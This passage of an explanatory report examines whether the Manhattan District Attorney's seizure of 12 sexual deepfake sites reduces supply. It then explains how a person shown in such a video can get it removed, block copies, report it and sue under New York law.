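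*From Celebrities to Anyone*, a study published in June 2026, covers 24,105 AI-made sexual images and related items that people posted on that board over 41 days. Fewer than a quarter of the requests got a response. On MrDeepFakes, nearly all paid requests had received a reply, so a buyer who had to move to the board would probably get worse service. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that closing a well-run marketplace can make deepfakes less convenient to get, even if another site gains posts.

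The same paper reports that most of the board's targets were not celebrities and that people made most of the images with freely available models. Someone with such a model on their own computer doesn't need a website, so seizing a domain does not stop them. Indicator counted the closure of MrDeepFakes as progress against the spread of fake nudes in 2025, but said they were still as easy to make as ever.

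People can also move the models that generate deepfakes to new sites. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that after one large model-sharing site banned models of real people in 2025, people transferred about 5,000 of them to another host. Each model can produce any number of new pictures, so closing a site that shares models could reduce the supply more than closing one that shows videos, unless someone has already saved the models.

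Some sexual deepfakes are also on sites that no prosecutor would seize. Cole reports that slightly altered pictures of well-known women, often in more revealing clothes than they wore, have been spreading on X. Many of these pictures may not count as intimate images under New York law.

Seizures are likely to hinder businesses like the 12 sites more than an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a fake himself.

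### Will the 12 sites stay closed?

The Manhattan District Attorney's Office has promised to watch for the sites returning under new domains. Bragg said it would try to take down any that reappeared, according to Greig. The office has not explained how it will look for them or how quickly it can act.

How quickly the office seizes replacement addresses will matter. Many booters were back within a day, but the second round of seizures came almost five months after the first. That gives an operator time to rebuild his search ranking and win back customers. If the office can get an order against a new address within a few days, he may decide that buying more is a waste of money.

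If operators reopen a seized site under a similar name, both regular customers and investigators can find it more easily. A completely new name is safer but loses whatever reputation the site had. Most of the returning booters chose a similar name, so the Manhattan office could catch many revived sites with fairly simple searches of new domain registrations.

The new domains may be harder to seize. Operators had registered 88 percent of the booter domains seized in December 2022 through American registrars, but only 69 percent of those seized the following May. The second group had only 13 domains, so the drop may be chance, but moving to a foreign registrar is an obvious precaution. The office also has to keep renewing the domains it already holds. The registrations of the booter domains that displayed seizure notices lapsed in August 2023, and Vu and colleagues warn that criminals can buy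 back some seized domains once they go on sale.

The news reports of 14 to 17 September 2026 were published too soon to show whether any of the 12 sites would return, and outsiders cannot easily check without a full list of them. Bragg's office could report how many had reopened, how quickly, and how many it had closed again, without naming any of them.

A site that stayed closed would not prove that supply had fallen, because its sellers might have moved to a competitor.

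### A hypothetical example

In an example with invented numbers, all sexual deepfake sites together get 1 million visits a month, and the 12 seized sites had 200,000 of them. After the seizure, some visitors follow the old sites to new addresses, some go to competitors and some stop visiting such sites.

| Hypothetical outcome | Follow to new addresses | Go to competitors | Stop | Total monthly visits | Change |
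|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old sites keep most visitors | 80% | 15% | 5% | 990,000 | −1% |
| Competitors gain most visitors | 15% | 65% | 20% | 960,000 | −4% |
| Half of the visitors give up | 10% | 40% | 50% | 900,000 | −10% |
| Nearly all visitors give up | 5% | 5% | 90% | 820,000 | −18% |

The total loss of traffic depends only on how many visits the seized sites had and what share of those visits stop. When competitors gain most of the visitors, the seized operators lose 85 percent of their traffic, but the whole trade loses only 4 percent. Tracking only the seized operators' sites would therefore make the seizure look more successful than it was.

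The drop in total visits depends equally on the seized sites' share of visits before the seizure. If they had 600,000 of a million visits and half of those visits stopped, the total would fall by 30 percent, compared with 2.5 percent if they had 50,000. Bragg's office has published no traffic figures, so the real share could be close to either of these.

Publicity could offset part of the fall in visits. If news of the seizure sent 30,000 new visits a month to competitors, a 4 percent drop would become a 1 percent drop. Growth in the trade could also hide the seizure's effect. If visits were otherwise growing by 2 percent a month, the total would recover from a 4 percent fall in about two months and from a 10 percent fall in between five and six. Visits would still be lower than they would have been without the seizure, but someone comparing only the totals before and after would conclude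 that it had done nothing.

Visits can also mislead in the other direction, because a man who stops visiting these sites after learning to make the videos at home would appear in the table as someone who gave up.

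## What can people shown in such videos do?

A person shown in a sexual deepfake has a good chance of getting it removed from a large social network within days, because federal law has required such networks to remove these images since 19 May 2026. She has much less power over a site that exists to sell them. Its operator can ignore her request, and she may then have to rely on a prosecutor or a lawsuit.

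### How do sexual deepfakes harm people?

Much of the research covers real intimate images as well as deepfakes. For *It's Torture for the Soul* (2021), Clare McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand who had experienced image-based sexual abuse. Many described their lives as split into before and after the abuse, and some lived in constant fear that the images would resurface. Interviews like these show what the harm is like, but not how common it is, since the people worst affected may be the most willing to talk.

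That fear applies equally to a deepfake, because anyone who saved a copy can post it again. The woman in the video may also have to convince an employer or a relative that it is fake.

Umbach and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2 percent, or about 350 people, said that someone had targeted them with such images. The figure may be higher among the young. Thorn, a charity that works against child sexual exploitation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and about 6 percent said someone had made a fake nude of them. A few careless answers can inflate percentages this small, but surveys also miss people who don't know that deepfakes of them exist.

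Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline recorded 521 incidents in 2015 and 22,264 in 2024, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). Those figures include real images as well as deepfakes, and they probably rose partly because more people learned about the helpline.

Deepfakes also put more women at risk of the threats that Bragg described in domestic violence cases. A woman who never let her partner take a nude photo used to be fairly safe from this kind of blackmail. Now he needs only an ordinary picture of her, and the threat can work even if he hasn't made a deepfake yet.

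The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, advises people facing such threats not to pay or send more images, to block the person and to go to the police. The FTC's guide also lists the National Domestic Violence Hotline, 1-800-799-7233. A woman who lives with the man threatening her may want to call it first, because blocking him could put her in danger.

### Getting the video off a social network

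Dana is a hypothetical physiotherapist in Manhattan. On Monday morning a colleague tells her that a fake sex video of her is on a large social network. She finds the same video on a deepfake site like the 12 that Bragg's office seized. Someone made it from a holiday selfie, and she suspects a former boyfriend who once threatened to make one.

She should save the evidence before she reports anything, as the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN advises. The links, usernames, dates and screenshots may be hard to recover once the platform removes the post. (If the person shown is under 18, she or her parents should go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children before copying anything, because the images may be illegal to possess.)

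Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a person shown in such a video can ask the platform to remove it. The request must be in writing and include their signature, enough information to find the video, a short statement that they did not consent to it, and a way to contact them. They can authorise someone else to send the request. The platform must remove the video within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. It must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, so the person does not have to report each one. According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, they do not need an account to make a request. The FTC also recommends that platforms give each request a tracking number.

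Finding the form can be the hardest part. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all but Apple's App Store. Bluesky appeared to accept reports only from people with a profile. The FTC tells people to report a platform that requires them to open an account.

A web search for the right form may also turn up advertisements for paid removal services, and Dana should be wary of them. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted the activities of one firm, Digital Forensics. The FTC (2026) accuses it of misleading blackmail victims into believing it would identify the criminals and stop the threats.

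Platforms did not reliably remove deepfakes when they had only their own rules to follow. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people on X. They reported half as nonconsensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks. Li concluded that legal pressure works and "platform goodwill doesn't", as quoted by Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*

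The test involved one platform and took place before the new duty existed, so X may do better now. The test also suggests a second route for Dana, which is to send a copyright complaint. She took the selfie, so she probably owns the copyright in it. An actress whose face came from a film or a press photo usually can't do this, because a studio or photographer owns the picture.

If the network misses the Wednesday deadline, Dana can complain to the FTC through its Take It Down website. The Act does not let her sue the platform herself.

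The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation. Just before the duty took effect, its chairman sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). The day after, the agency warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools and appeared to have no removal process, according to its press release. Those warnings may not help victims much, since such tools usually publish nothing that could be taken down.

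In September the FTC was still explaining how to file complaints, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Searches in early December 2026 found no FTC lawsuit or fine under the Act. Companies may be complying, or the FTC may still be investigating. Until it penalises someone, platforms can only guess how large a fine they will face for missing a deadline.

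Platforms may remove too much. The Act protects a company that takes down lawful material in good faith, and Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries about false reports against trans people and sex workers who post consensual material. That is a serious drawback, but the same incentive makes this route quicker for Dana.

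Many deepfakes circulate in private groups and disappearing messages, where she may not see them. The duty does little about these copies, because she can't tell a platform where to find a post she doesn't know about.

### Blocking new copies and search results

People shown in such videos can use StopNCII, a free service run by the Revenge Porn Helpline. They select the video on their own device, and the software turns it into a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Only the hash leaves the device. Participating companies compare it with files on their services and can remove matches or block new uploads of them. People have used StopNCII to protect 2,000,000 images, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*.

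News reports disagree about whether StopNCII works for deepfakes. Engadget's *Microsoft joins coalition to scrub revenge and deepfake porn from Bing* reports that it does, while the same site's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* reports that it doesn't work for AI-generated images. The likely explanation is that it can block an existing deepfake but not one made later. A hash identifies a file however it was made, but if Dana's former boyfriend generates a second video from the same selfie, that video will have a different hash. The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025) also describes this limitation. Editing a video can defeat some kinds of hash too.

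She also needs a copy of the video to hash. If she has only heard that a deepfake of her exists, downloading it from a specialist site may mean paying the person who made it. StopNCII's partners include Meta, Reddit, Pornhub, Snap and X, but a site that profits from deepfakes has no reason to join them.

Removal from search results matters more for that kind of site. Google's removal form has an option for content that falsely shows someone in a sexual act. If Google accepts Dana's request, the video stays on the site but becomes much harder for her patients and colleagues to find. Google has said it also looks for duplicates and lowers the ranking of sites with many such removals, so her request may help other women shown on the same site.

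In September 2025, Google announced in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* that it would start using StopNCII's hashes to find matches itself. Adam Dodge, who founded the advocacy group End Technology-Enabled Abuse, told The Star that this still leaves victims to do the reporting. Dana would have to send a separate request to Bing, and perhaps start again if the site moves to a new address, but she should still send the requests early.

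### When the site ignores her

By Wednesday the social network has removed the video. The specialist site hasn't replied.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to such a site because it covers services that regularly publish or host NCII, even if they are not mainly forums for users' posts, as the FTC (2026) explained in its warning letter. But a deepfake site has more reason than a social network to resist deleting a video, because such videos are what it sells. Its operator may also have hidden his name or live abroad, which would make the $53,088 penalty hard to enforce.

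Sending him a request can also be risky, because it must include Dana's contact details and confirms that she has seen the video. Kevin Bollaert charged victims for taking down their photos, and another operator could do the same. She would be safer having a lawyer or an advocate send the request. She can also complain to the company that hosts the site or the one that registered its domain name, since many of these companies prohibit such material in their terms.

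A domain seizure doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation. One court order can block access to every video at an address, including videos of people who don't know they are on the site. If each of the 1,200 people depicted on the 12 sites had had to request removal herself, she would have had to find the video first, and an operator could have refused every request. But Dana's video could still return at another address.

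She can't apply for a seizure warrant herself. What she can do is report the site to someone who can.

### Reporting it to investigators

Victims can call the Manhattan District Attorney's Cyber Crime Bureau at 212-335-9600. Dana should have her saved links and screenshots ready, along with any messages in which her former boyfriend threatened her. Those messages could be her most useful evidence, because New York's intimate-image law requires intent to harm and they help show that he had it.

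Investigators can demand records that a private person can't easily get, and with enough evidence they can charge the man or seek an order against the site. One survivor's report began the case against the 12 sites, but the office has not published how long after her report the seizure came. A call to the bureau also doesn't oblige it to act, so Dana is better off sending her removal requests straight away than waiting for an investigator to call back.

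The FBI has an online form for people whose explicit images were posted without their permission. In October 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice encouraged victims to use it whether their images were on the stolen-image site it had just seized or "elsewhere online". The form fits Dana's case poorly because the FBI designed it mainly to learn about stolen pictures. Its questions cover how someone obtained the images and whether they came from a social media or cloud account. It also doesn't offer to remove anything. Filling it in could still help investigators connect her video to others on the same site. She can report the threats separately by calling 1-800-225-5324.

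### Suing the person responsible

A lawsuit is usually the slowest route, but it is the only one here designed to compensate Dana. Two sections of New York's Civil Rights Law let people sue over intimate images, and neither requires a criminal case first.

| | Section 52-b | Section 52-c |
|---|---|---|
| What the defendant intended or knew | Acted to harass, annoy or alarm her | Knew, or should have known, that she did not consent |
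| Expectation that the image would stay private | Required | Not required |
| Threats to publish | Covered | Not covered |
| Order to a website to remove the image | Specifically allowed | No specific provision |

Section 52-c, which legislators wrote for sexual deepfakes, fits the video itself better. Dana wouldn't have to show why her former boyfriend posted it, and a seller on a celebrity site couldn't avoid liability by proving that he only wanted money. Labelling the video as fake is no defence either.

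Section 52-b is harder to apply. It covers images "created or altered by digitization", but it also requires that the image "was taken" when the person expected it to stay private, according to the New York State Senate's *Private right of action for unlawful dissemination or publication* (2024). Nobody took Dana's video, and her selfie was public. Legislators removed similar wording from the criminal law in 2023 but left it in section 52-b. A judge might interpret the section broadly, because otherwise its reference to digitization would give people shown in deepfakes very little help.

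A claim under section 52-b would be worth trying because, unlike the intimate-image law, the section covers threats. It also lets a person seek an order for a website to remove an image, and gives New York courts power over sites that show state residents, as far as the Constitution and federal law permit. Section 230 may block such an order when a user supplied the video. In 2018 California's highest court ruled that Section 230 protected Yelp from an order to remove a customer's reviews of a law firm. New York courts don't have to follow that ruling, but an operator abroad might ignore a removal order anyway.

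Dana also has to know whom to sue. If her former boyfriend denies posting the video, she can ask a court to make a company identify the account's owner. A Manhattan judge ordered Google to do this in 2009 for Liskula Cohen, a model whom an anonymous blogger had insulted. That won't help if the owner gave a false name and paid in cryptocurrency. If Dana wins, the court can award damages, including punitive damages, and make the defendant pay her lawyer, but she may have trouble collecting the money. She may also have to ask the judge for permission to sue under a pseudonym, so that the case doesn't lead more people to the video.

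Under both sections she has three years from publication to sue, or one year from when she discovered the video or reasonably should have, whichever ends later. The second period matters for people shown on the 12 seized sites who still don't know about the videos. A defendant might say that news of the seizure should have alerted them, but that would be hard to argue while the district attorney's office hasn't published their names or a full list of the sites.
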